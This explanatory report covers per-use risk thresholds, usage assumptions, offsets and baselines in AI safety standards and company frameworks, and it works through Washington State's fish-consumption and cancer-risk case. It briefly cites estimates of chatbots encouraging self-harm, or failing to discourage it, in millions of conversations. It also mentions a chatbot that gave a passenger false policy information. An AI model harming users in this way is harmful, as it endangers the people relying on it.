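# Risk thresholds and usage assumptions in acceptable-risk standards for AI systems

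## What a risk threshold per use says and what it leaves out

A risk threshold per use is a limit on how likely a system may be to cause a defined harm each time someone uses it. Civil aviation has used such limits for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite that figure in arguing that developers and regulators of the most capable AI systems should also state how much risk is too much. For AI, a use could be a conversation, a completed task or an hour of work by an autonomous agent. A limit per use gives testers a number to confirm or refute. It equals the total harm someone has decided to tolerate divided by the amount of use someone has assumed, and a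 reader cannot recover either number from the limit alone.

### Risk, and who calls it acceptable

In safety work, risk means a probability combined with a severity. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines it this way, and the EU AI Act's definition is nearly the same. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that the Act leaves open how to combine the two. The most direct way is to calculate expected harm by multiplying the probability of each harmful event by its severity and adding up the products. Severity here is the size of the harm in the unit the standard uses, such as deaths or euros.

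People have to choose the acceptable level of risk, because no measurement yields it. ISO/IEC use "acceptable" and "tolerable" risk as synonyms for the level that people accept in a given context, in light of society's current values. An engineer can estimate that a service will injure 50 people a year, but whether that is too many depends on what the service is good for, what it would cost to reduce the number, and who bears the harm. Regulators have reached very different answers. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable probabilities ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year across industries and jurisdictions.

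Someone has to choose the acceptable level of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that in aviation the FAA, rather than the individual company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI companies have so far made this choice implicitly, whenever they decided to release a model. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set the level, but for now they would use risk thresholds to inform decisions, not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

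### The identity behind the threshold

Suppose that people use a system N times in a year, that each use carries on average a probability p of a defined harm, and that each such harm has severity s. Then:

total expected harm = N × p × s

Put the most harm that the standard will tolerate, L, on the left-hand side and solve for the probability:

per-use threshold = L ÷ (N × s)

In an invented example, a company offers AI health advice to the public, and a regulator decides to tolerate 50 serious harms a year from it. The regulator assumes 500 million conversations a year and counts each serious harm as one, so s is 1. The risk threshold per conversation is therefore 50 divided by 500 million, or 1 in 10 million.

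| Term | Meaning | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk limit (L) | The most expected harm a standard tolerates over a stated period and population | 50 serious harms a year |
| Unit of use | What the standard counts as one use: a query, token, conversation, completed task, agent-hour or user-year | One conversation |
| Exposure | How much contact people have with a source of harm; for AI, how much they use a system, who they are and what access they have | The conversations that the public really holds |
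| Exposure assumption (N) | The amount of exposure a standard presumes when it turns a total risk limit into a per-use threshold | 500 million conversations a year |
| Per-use threshold | The highest probability of a defined harm that a standard allows for one unit of use | 1 in 10 million |

The limit and s must be in the same units. If the regulator had stated the limit as 5 deaths a year, and one serious harm in ten were fatal, s would be 0.1 deaths and the probability would be 5 ÷ (500 million × 0.1), which is again 1 in 10 million. This probability is an average, so the identity holds even if a conversation about chest pain is far more dangerous than one about hay fever. It also holds if failures come in clusters, such as after a faulty update, although the harm in any one year may then be far from the expected figure.

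Risk analysts keep the two sides of the identity separate. The Society for Risk Analysis (2018) glossary lists both expected deaths per year and expected deaths per 100 million hours of exposure. Calculating the first from the second requires the number of hours worked in a year. An industry with a rate of 2 deaths per 100 million hours can expect 2 deaths a year if its people work 100 million hours, and 20 if they work a billion. The ISO/IEC guide, by contrast, includes exposure in the probability of harm, along with the occurrence of a hazardous event and the chance of avoiding the injury. That is reasonable for a machine with a known operator, but for a service whose use can multiply within a year, it hides the quantity most likely to change. A drafter who works from the guide therefore has to state exposure separately.

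The choice of event matters just as much. Gasiola and colleagues observe that the same AI system can look low-risk if the event is "this interaction causes harm" and high-risk if the event is "some interaction causes harm during the year". For the health service, the first probability is 1 in 10 million. The second, if failures are independent, is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^500,000,000, which is practically 1. Where the law leaves the choice of event to the provider, the provider can pick the one with the lower probability, a form of what Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking".

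### Offset and usage drift

Now suppose that the regulator underestimated use, and the public actually holds 5 billion conversations a year. Correcting only the exposure assumption would cut the threshold to 1 in 100 million, and the company would have to make its service ten times safer per conversation. But in the same revision, the regulator raises the total risk limit from 50 to 500. Five hundred divided by 5 billion is 1 in 10 million, so the company's obligation stays the same. This is an *offset*, a pair of changes to the total risk limit and the exposure assumption that wholly or partly cancel, so that the per-use threshold changes little or not at all. Washington State's proposed water-quality rule contained an offset, pairing a higher assumed consumption of fish with a higher tolerated cancer risk.

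An offset can also run the other way and make an unchanged threshold look stricter. If the regulator lowers the limit from 50 harms to 5 and, elsewhere in the standard, lowers the assumed use from 500 million conversations to 50 million, it can truthfully announce a limit ten times stricter, but the threshold is still 1 in 10 million. If the public still has 500 million conversations a year, a service that just meets the threshold will still harm about 50 people a year.

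With severity unchanged, a single ratio exposes both cases:

new threshold ÷ old threshold = (new limit ÷ old limit) ÷ (new assumed use ÷ old assumed use)

If both numbers have changed and the result is 1, the change in the limit has completely offset the change in assumed use. If assumed use goes up tenfold and the limit only doubles, to 100, the result is 0.2, which means the threshold has become five times stricter. The offset is partial, because correcting assumed use alone would have made the threshold ten times stricter. A drafter can get the same effect by redefining serious harm, so the comparison has to include s whenever it has changed.

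*Usage drift* is the rise in total harm when use grows and the per-use threshold stays fixed. It can happen without any revision to the standard or any announcement. The standard keeps its limit of 50 a year, its assumption of 500 million conversations and its threshold of 1 in 10 million. If use climbs to 5 billion conversations, the company still passes every test, but expected harm rises to 500 a year.

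| Invented case | Total risk limit | Assumed use | Per-use threshold | Actual use | Expected harms a year at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 500 million | 1 in 10 million | 500 million | 50 |
| Use corrected, limit kept | 50 | 5 billion | 1 in 100 million | 5 billion | 50 |
| Offset | 500 | 5 billion | 1 in 10 million | 5 billion | 500 |
| Offset that looks stricter | 5 | 50 million | 1 in 10 million | 500 million | 50 |
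| Usage drift | 50 | 500 million | 1 in 10 million | 5 billion | 500 |

The first offset and the drift both result in 500 harms. In the offset, someone changed two numbers in a document, so there is an old version to compare with the new one and an author to question. Drift leaves the document unchanged but out of date, so only figures on actual use would reveal it, and the company may be the only party that has them.

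A real case comes close to drift. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US users turned to chatbots for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. It estimates that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The failure rate fell from 60% to 33%, but the number of failures grew by two thirds. To keep the total at 2.4 million, the rate would have had to fall to 20%.

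These numbers are rough. Mengesha and colleagues extended OpenAI's published data on ChatGPT to all chatbots, and they rate their own confidence as medium. Their simulation gives 59% weight to the reading that use grew while harm per use did not, and 32% to no classification. OpenAI also measured its share of bad answers on challenging conversations, which probably overstates the share in ordinary ones. A bad answer also does not necessarily injure anyone.

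Neither an offset nor drift is wrong in itself. With ten times as many conversations, many more people may get advice, including some who would otherwise have had none, and Koessler and colleagues accept that greater benefits can justify a less strict limit. Aviation openly accepts drift. A limit per flight-hour allows twice as many expected failures when airlines fly twice as many hours, but passengers also get twice as much flying. But benefits may not grow in proportion to use, since a user's tenth question about the same rash is worth less than the first, and the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit. ISO/IEC do call for review of the tolerable level, but they single out progress that makes lower risk affordable, which is a reason to lower a limit.

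Regulators therefore have to argue publicly for whichever option they choose. Others can contest the decision if a regulator reports that use was ten times the estimate, that keeping the limit on total harm would have required a threshold of 1 in 100 million, and that it considered 500 harms a year acceptable given the service's benefits. Publishing only the unchanged threshold hides that decision. With drift, the honest course is to state at the outset whether total harm may grow with use.

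### What the threshold cannot show

Even when both numbers are declared, a per-use threshold is an average over everyone. It does not give *individual risk*, the probability of harm to one person over a period, which depends on how much that person uses the system. Under the same threshold of 1 in 10 million, someone who consults the health service every day runs a larger risk than someone who tries it once. Regulators in other industries often set one limit for individual risk and another for accidents that kill several people at once.

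The second of those limits exists because risks with the same expected harm can differ in how often harm occurs and how severe it is. For example, a 1 in 10 million chance of one death per use has the same expected harm as a 1 in 10 billion chance of 1,000 deaths. Over 500 million uses a year, the first risk causes about 50 deaths every year, while the second causes none in most years and 1,000 about once every twenty years. Gasiola and colleagues call this the blind spot of expected risk, since a very severe but improbable harm can be rated as minimal. The Society for Risk Analysis says expected consequences can be informative for large populations and for individual risk, "but not otherwise". A threshold derived from the identity therefore suits frequent, countable harms such as bad medical advice much better than it suits an engineered pandemic.

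Some harms cannot be attributed to any single use. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of a person's interactions with an AI system, even if no interaction breaks a rule on its own. One can still calculate p by dividing the yearly total of such harm by the number of conversations, but a tester who examines conversations one at a time will not find the harm.

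Exposure also depends on the *release condition*, the terms on which people can use a model: open weights, a public interface, access for vetted users or internal use only. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which uses expected harm as the basis for limits on misuse, includes release conditions in the risk model for that reason. Two releases of the same model can have the same failure rate per conversation but very different users, and when the weights are open, the developer cannot count the conversations.

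Frontier AI companies have mostly avoided these numbers. Ziosi and colleagues find that the companies usually use a *capability threshold*, a level of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards. It serves as a proxy for risk but doesn't state a probability of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that no provider expressed its risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability. Capabilities are easier to test than risk, which is a good reason to base thresholds on them. But a capability threshold doesn't account for how much a model is used, so it stays the same even if the number of users rises tenfold. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds. A standard built that way again relies on a total risk limit and an exposure assumption, but both are one step further removed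 from the threshold that the reader sees.

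## Find the risk limit and the usage assumption in an AI standard

Few AI laws, codes or company policies state a total risk limit or an exposure assumption. To judge how strict such a text is, a reader has to check which of the calculation's six parts it includes: the harm, its probability, the period, the unit of use, the assumed amount of use, and the baseline, meaning the situation the text compares the risk with.

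### Six items to look for

| Item | What it looks like in a text | What a gap leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A countable event with a minimum size, such as deaths or euros of damage | Which events count |
| Probability | A number or range attached to that harm | How often the harm may happen |
| Period | A year, or the time a model stays in service | Whether the allowance starts afresh each year |
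| Unit of use | A conversation, a request, an agent-hour | What a tester should count |
| Assumed use | A number of units, with the release condition | How much harm the threshold permits in total |
| Baseline | A world without AI, today's models, or competitors' models | How much of the harm counts as the system's own |

A threshold's number depends on which harms it covers, so the number can change a lot while the permitted risk barely changes. Koessler and colleagues give an example from US rocket launches. Regulators used to apply a separate threshold of 30 in a million to each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a single threshold of 100 in a million for all three together. The total permitted risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but a reader who compared 30 with 100 would wrongly conclude that it had more than tripled.

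A limit for a shorter period must also be lower, because it covers less of the total risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would suit the way companies plan, but a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so a twelve-month limit could miss it. The standard should also specify which consequences count. For example, a limit might cover harm to users and harm by criminals but exclude job losses caused by AI.

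Many texts use a word such as "severe", "significant" or "acceptable" where they could give a number. The reader should record the word but treat the item as missing. Regulators in other industries have set such different numbers for "acceptable" that a tester can learn almost nothing from the word alone.

### What laws and codes specify

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risk until what remains, both for each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable". The provision, which Koessler and colleagues quote, does not specify who judges this, and it gives no probability, period or amount of use. The word "overall" means a provider must add hazards together, but the provider can still choose whether to do so for one use of the system or for a year of use by everyone.

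For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act has a code of practice that companies can sign to demonstrate compliance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports that the code calls for signatories to model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define those methods. Specialists also disagree on what the state of the art is. Two companies could therefore both follow the code and produce estimates that nobody can compare.

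Before the code, 16 companies made a looser promise at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define those thresholds by model capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or deployment contexts. A threshold based on deployment context could have accounted for exposure, but no company had to use one.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These figures set the minimum size of a catastrophe, but they don't limit total risk or how probable such an event may be. The statutory risk is the same whether a developer estimates the chance at 1 in 100 a year or 1 in a million. SB 53 also counts harm per incident, so a health service that injures 500 people a year, one at a time, stays below the minimum however many people use it.

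The company then largely decides the level of risk. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a developer that violates its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. It would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise to act "as appropriate".

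### What the companies' frameworks specify

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has produced the most detailed assessment of these frameworks. In December 2025 its researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, most adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

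One group of criteria concerned risk tolerance, the most risk that a company is willing to accept. No framework expressed this tolerance as severity multiplied by probability, though the assessors found parts of that calculation in several. Meta scored highest on risk tolerance overall, at 22%, because it described the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent. OpenAI specified how large a severe harm is, but the assessors could not tell what probability of that harm it would accept. NVIDIA scored risks by multiplying their likelihood, severity and observability, but it set no limit on the score. No company documented a process for deciding how much risk to tolerate.

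The frameworks did little better on the unit and the amount of use. The assessors looked for numerical limits on safeguards, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions. Such a limit would be close to a per-use threshold, with one attempt as the unit. No company scored above 10% on this criterion. Ten of the twelve also scored 10% or less on tracking risk factors outside the model, such as the skills of attackers or the falling cost of drawing out a model's abilities. These factors help determine who can use a model to cause harm, so a company that does not track them will not notice when its exposure changes.

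The percentages depend on the assessors' judgement and on a benchmark they call aspirational. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The assessors graded only the published text, which may understate or overstate what a company does. But the finding that the product of severity and probability is missing doesn't depend on the weights, and anyone can check it by opening the documents.

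Two companies revised their frameworks during the assessment, and both removed numbers. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds was AI research progressing at, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate. The next version referred to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. Either company may have had good reasons, such as learning that a number was badly chosen, but a reader needs both the old and new numbers to detect an offset.

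#### Anthropic's revisions in 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has rewritten its policy since the assessors scored version 2.2. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy aimed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic also promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry.

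The policy now lists the triggers for stronger safeguards in a column headed "Capability or usage threshold". One trigger covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity to pursue goals on their own and to deceive. Reliance and access are forms of exposure, so two companies with equally capable models could fall on different sides of this threshold. But Anthropic doesn't specify how many agents, tasks or hours count as heavy reliance.

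The numbers the policy does give describe capability. A model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also met if AI automation has plausibly doubled the rate at which AI capabilities advance. Anthropic had to clarify this second test in April, after readers pointed out that the earlier wording could mean doubling either progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Doubling productivity need not double progress, so the threshold could have been much easier to reach under the productivity reading. A number without a clear unit is another gap to write down.

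The revisions added more information about risk but no limit on it. Every three to six months, Anthropic has to publish a report that analyses the risk left after its safeguards, threat by threat, and explains whether the benefits justify it. The company says these reports quantify risk, which would let outsiders follow the estimates from one report to the next. Outsiders still could not check an estimate against a limit, because the table of thresholds gives no acceptable probability. Its standard is instead a "strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also logs its revisions, so readers can trace them.

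The texts also differ in the harm they start from:

| Text | Smallest harm in scope | How probable it may be |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No number |
| xAI's framework, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | No number |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No number |
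| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.0 | "Severe harm", undefined | "Heightened risk", undefined |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4, on novel biological and chemical weapons | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Users not "significantly more likely" to cause it |

An attack that kills 200 people is catastrophic under the state laws and large enough for xAI's definition, but too small for OpenAI's. Even if all these companies promised the same probability limit, their promises would cover different harms. Definitions may also differ between one company's own published texts, since Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents.

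### The case for writing the numbers down

Koessler and colleagues argue that explicit risk thresholds would improve on this, mainly because a limit on risk concerns the harm itself. A capability threshold, by contrast, may stop a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. Limits in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would also let a company treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently. Otherwise it may spend heavily on the smaller danger. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could get this benefit by comparing risk estimates without setting a limit.

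A limit has an advantage over an estimate because it can be set before the model is built. Once a company has built a model, it has a strong incentive to judge the estimated risk acceptable, whatever the estimate is. Setting the limit beforehand makes that harder. A limit also lets the company choose its own safeguards, so a regulator need not write today's techniques into a rule that will outlast them.

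The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents, so estimates depend on risk models and expert judgement. Jackson and colleagues add that the methods of the nuclear and aerospace industries rely on engineers being able to specify in advance how a system may fail, which they cannot do for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about attackers and society's weak points, so neither can complete the whole calculation alone.

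A limit could also lead a company to lower its risk estimate, because it can no longer argue about what is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues propose that separate assessors estimate each step towards a biological attack, from the idea to the release, so that none of them controls the result. The exposure assumption needs the same protection, because a low forecast of use makes the per-use threshold more lenient.

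Another objection to setting a risk limit is that a general-purpose model has too many effects for its developer to answer for all of them. Koessler and colleagues would start with single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no downstream company could be held accountable. A further objection is that choosing a limit means deciding what a life is worth and how much caution uncertainty calls for. That is difficult, but publishing the limit would let others dispute the choice.

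Koessler and colleagues advise using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. To do this, a company first decides how much risk it would accept. It then models the paths that lead from a capability to harm. Finally, it looks for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit unless it added safeguards.

In an invented example, a company is willing to accept two additional successful attacks on hospitals a year. It expects criminals to make 1,000 attempts a year with its model, so it can accept a rise of 0.2 percentage points in their success rate. Experts judge that a model would cause such a rise once it scores 70% on a certain hacking test, so the company sets its capability threshold at 70%. That threshold depends on the exposure assumption of 1,000 attempts, but a reader who sees only the 70% figure can't tell. If criminals make 10,000 attempts instead, a model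 just below the threshold could add almost 20 successful attacks a year.

The company could also have reduced the number of attempts by restricting access, which is the effect a cyber-risk calculation from July 2026 gives to restricted access. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm is. This can make a threshold too strict if criminals cannot get the model or hospitals have improved their defences. Leaving out exposure can also make a threshold too lenient, as the invented company's mistake shows.

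Exceeding the limit would not automatically block a release. Koessler and colleagues suggest that the company might have to inform its board or a regulator, or run further tests. It could also leave a capability threshold unchanged despite a worrying estimate, if the capability brings substantial benefits or the estimate looks unreliable. This is a sensible use of uncertain numbers, provided that the company publishes the limit and the assumed use together with the capability threshold, since readers would otherwise see only the test score.

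### Failure budgets: a rate without a total

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), a proposal from August 2026, has the opposite gap. It suggests giving AI applications a "failure budget", an allowed number of failures per 1,000 requests. The budget depends on the application's class: decision-critical, customer-facing, internal productivity or experimental. A reader can immediately fill in the unit and the probability. The class also gives some indication of severity, since an error in a medical decision usually matters more than one in an internal draft.

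The budget limits the rate of failures but not their total number. If it allowed one failure per 1,000 requests, for example, an application that handles 10,000 requests a day could fail 10 times a day and stay within budget, and one that handles 10 million could fail 10,000 times. Because the number of allowed failures grows with every request, the budget places no limit on usage drift. That may be fine for a tool that drafts internal memos, but it is much harder to defend in the decision-critical class.

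The budget also depends on someone noticing the failures. Bajaj examined 36 production incidents verifiable from public records and found that 53% had been silent, meaning that monitoring did not detect them. In one case, Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare retroactively, which the airline's policy did not allow. No part of the system compared the answer with the policy, so an automatic count would have recorded a successful request. Incidents that reach courts and regulators are not a random sample of failures, so the 53% can't be used to correct a measured failure rate. But they show that an application can stay within its budget because its monitoring is poor.

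### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

The last item in the reading procedure is the baseline, and it can undermine all the others. Criminals attacked computer networks long before they had AI, so it would make little sense to attribute every attack to a new model. When AI adds to an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues therefore generally prefer to limit *marginal risk*, the increase that the AI system causes. They would state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But they find it unclear whether to measure the increase against a world without current AI systems or the world as it is, and whether the latter should include the company's own earlier models.

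The choice matters because a limit on marginal risk permits a total that the limit itself does not show:

total harm permitted = harm in the baseline + permitted increase

In a hypothetical case, criminals would carry out 100 serious cyberattacks a year without AI, and existing models have raised the number to 120. A regulator allows a new model to raise the total to at most 25 attacks above the level without AI. The regulator then announces a stricter rule, under which a new model may add no more than 10 attacks to the current level.

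| Invented rule | Baseline | Permitted increase | Total permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 attacks a year, without AI | 25 | 125 |
| New | 120 attacks a year, with existing models | 10 | 130 |

The permitted increase has fallen by 60%, but the permitted total has risen. A higher baseline has offset the stricter limit, as a change in the exposure assumption could. The new rule also becomes looser over time, even if its wording stays the same. If ten more models each add 9 attacks, and each becomes part of the baseline for the next, all ten comply and the total reaches 210.

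Several company frameworks contain a baseline of this kind. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Google DeepMind compares its models with those already widely available, and since version 3.0 it may justify a release on the grounds that the model adds little to the risk from competitors. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so a second model with the same dangerous ability might never cross it. Anthropic's version 2.2 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had already created the danger.

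The companies have a serious argument for this. Anthropic reasons that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research, which might leave the total risk higher than if it had continued. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly warns that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company whose competitors use weaker safeguards. In the invented case, a limit of 10 attacks above the level without AI would have blocked every new model, because existing models had already added 20.

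The argument is strongest when the harm would happen anyway because an attacker who cannot use one model will use another, and much weaker when each new model helps additional attackers. Koessler and colleagues also warn against counting the models that competitors are expected to release, since every company could then behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

Under Anthropic's current policy, the company must publish how it compared itself with its competitors if it finds that the industry's risk is high in absolute terms and relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Readers can therefore see when the baseline mattered, but the policy doesn't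 limit how far the baseline may move.

A drafter can stop the baseline from moving by giving it a date. Anthropic does something like this in its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, which depends on whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. New releases by competitors cannot change that baseline. But the comparison will become harder to make as fewer people work without newer models, because evaluators will have to estimate what a team could have done with the old ones.

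## Recognise an offset: fish consumption and cancer risk in Washington State

An offset is easiest to recognise where a regulator publishes both its formula and the numbers it uses. Washington State did this when it revised its limits on toxic chemicals in rivers, lakes and coastal waters. In July 2014, Governor Jay Inslee proposed that the state assume people eat 175 grams of fish a day instead of 6.5. This would make the limits stricter, but he also proposed loosening them by raising the cancer risk the state tolerates from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. Inslee dropped the increase in tolerated risk in 2015, but the dispute moved to less conspicuous parts of the formula and went on for years.

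### The formula

Under the US Clean Water Act, states set these limits and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves or rejects them. The limits protect people who spend a lifetime eating local fish and drinking untreated water from rivers and lakes. For a chemical that causes cancer, the calculation is:

pollutant limit = (tolerated cancer risk × body weight) ÷ (cancer potency × (water drunk + fish eaten × build-up in fish))

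A technical document by EPA (2019) explains the inputs and gives the values that Washington eventually chose:

| Input | Meaning | Washington's value in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated cancer risk | The added chance of cancer that the state accepts from a lifetime's exposure to one chemical | 1 in a million, with an exception for PCBs |
| Body weight | The weight of an average adult | 80 kg |
| Cancer potency | A cautious estimate of how much each unit of daily dose adds to the lifetime risk | Differs by chemical |
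| Water drunk | Daily intake, set so that about 90% of adults drink less | 2.4 litres |
| Fish eaten | Daily intake of fish and shellfish | 175 g |
| Build-up in fish | How concentrated the chemical becomes in fish compared with the water | Differs by chemical |

Multiplying the amount of fish eaten by the build-up factor gives the amount of water that contains the same quantity of the chemical. If a chemical is 100,000 times as concentrated in fish as in the water around them, someone who eats 175 grams of fish takes in as much of it as they would by drinking 17,500 litres of that water.

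Like the formula for a per-use threshold, this one divides the tolerated harm by the assumed exposure. But the tolerated harm here is the risk to an individual from a single chemical. EPA generally assumes that carcinogens have no safe dose and that the risk rises in proportion to the dose. Raising the tolerated risk tenfold therefore raises every limit tenfold, whereas the effect of raising the assumed fish consumption depends on the chemical.

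### Why the fish figure had to change

The figure of 6.5 grams a day, about one serving a month, came from a national study in 1973 and 1974 in which people kept food diaries for three days, according to InvestigateWest's *Inslee weighs tenfold increase in cancer risk for fish eaters*. Later studies of Northwest tribes found much higher consumption. The average fish eater in the Suquamish Tribe ate about 14 pounds a month, or roughly 210 grams a day.

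The state's Department of Ecology began a correction in 2011. Governor Christine Gregoire, Inslee's predecessor, told the department to start over in 2012, a day after a senior Boeing executive objected to her about tighter limits. The department still finished its review of the evidence. Its *Fish consumption rate* page dates the final report to January 2013, after several hundred comments on the first draft.

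By then officials were also looking at the rest of the formula. In his slides, Susewind (2013), a department official, named arsenic, mercury and PCBs (a family of long-lived industrial chemicals) as the pollutants that most worried companies and sewage plant operators. He listed "different human health criteria inputs" among the possible solutions.

In February 2014, Inslee gave his advisers two options, both of which raised the fish consumption figure. The state could keep the tolerated cancer risk at 1 in a million and give polluters exemptions or many years to comply, or it could tolerate ten times that risk. In July he chose the higher risk.

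### The same proposal for two chemicals

Take two invented chemicals with the same cancer potency, a lifetime risk of 1 for each milligram per kilogram of body weight per day. The first builds up strongly in fish, with a factor of 100,000 litres per kilogram. The second has a factor of 1, so it hardly builds up at all. Under the old assumptions, the limit for the first is:

(0.000001 × 80) ÷ (1 × (2.4 + 0.0065 × 100,000)) = 0.00000012 milligrams, or 0.12 nanograms, per litre

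The other limits follow in the same way, with body weight and drinking water unchanged throughout:

| Version of the rule | Tolerated risk | Fish eaten per day | Limit with strong build-up (ng per litre) | Limit with little build-up (ng per litre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 1 in a million | 6.5 g | 0.123 | 33.2 |
| Fish figure corrected | 1 in a million | 175 g | 0.0046 | 31.1 |
| 2014 proposal | 1 in 100,000 | 175 g | 0.046 | 311 |

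For the first chemical, correcting the fish figure alone makes the limit about 27 times stricter. The proposal also raises the tolerated risk tenfold, which partly offsets the correction and leaves the limit only 2.7 times stricter. People take in nearly all of the second chemical by drinking water, so correcting the fish figure lowers its limit by less than 7%. The tenfold increase in tolerated risk outweighs that reduction and makes the limit more than nine times looser.

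The two changes cancel at a build-up factor of about 196. The proposal would have tightened limits for chemicals with a higher factor and loosened them for those with a lower one. In waters that nobody uses as a drinking supply, the formula leaves out drinking water, and the proposal would have tightened the limit 2.7-fold for all of these chemicals. Limits could therefore have loosened only where the state also protected drinking water.

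Kelly Susewind, by then a special assistant to the department's director, told the magazine High Country News that Inslee's advisers were surprised to find, when they did the calculations, that some protection would weaken. They responded with a cap, which the Washington State Department of Ecology's *Washington State Water Quality Standards* (2016) records as a rule that no new limit could be higher than the existing federal one, except for arsenic. Inslee could then promise "no backsliding". For the second invented chemical, the cap would have kept the limit at 33.2 nanograms, and the offset would have been complete.

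Arsenic shows how much an exception to such a promise can matter. The rule that the state finally adopted set the arsenic limit at 10 micrograms per litre, the same as for treated drinking water. The existing federal limit for waters that people fish in and drink from was 0.018 micrograms per litre, more than 500 times lower. The state pointed to high natural levels of arsenic and to other states that used the 10-microgram limit, but EPA rejected the change in 2016 and again in 2019.

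### Two baselines

Tribes and environmental groups accused Inslee of undoing his own correction. Fran Wilshusen, habitat director of the Northwest Indian Fisheries Commission, told High Country News that the state was "giving with one hand and taking away with the other". Chris Wilke of Puget Soundkeeper Alliance, which had campaigned for a realistic fish figure, said keeping things from getting worse was not why the campaign began. Jim Peters of the Squaxin Island Tribe objected to officials accepting a higher cancer risk for people who eat a lot of fish than for everyone else.

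*Washington State's Numbers Game*, by Earthjustice, the legal organisation that represented several of these groups, found further changes in the draft rule. The department had raised the assumed body weight to 80 kg, which loosens every limit, and changed the share of exposure it attributed to fish and water. Each change might be defensible by itself, and 80 kg is the average weight of a US adult, but a reader who compared only the figures for fish consumption and cancer risk would have missed both.

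Inslee replied that the proposal would reduce people's actual risk. The formula can test this if one calculates the lifetime cancer risk for different people when the water is exactly at the limit:

| Chemical and person | Old rule | Fish figure corrected | 2014 proposal, without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong build-up, eats 6.5 g a day | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 27 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
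| Strong build-up, eats 175 g a day | 1 in 37,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Little build-up, eats 6.5 g a day | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 107,000 |
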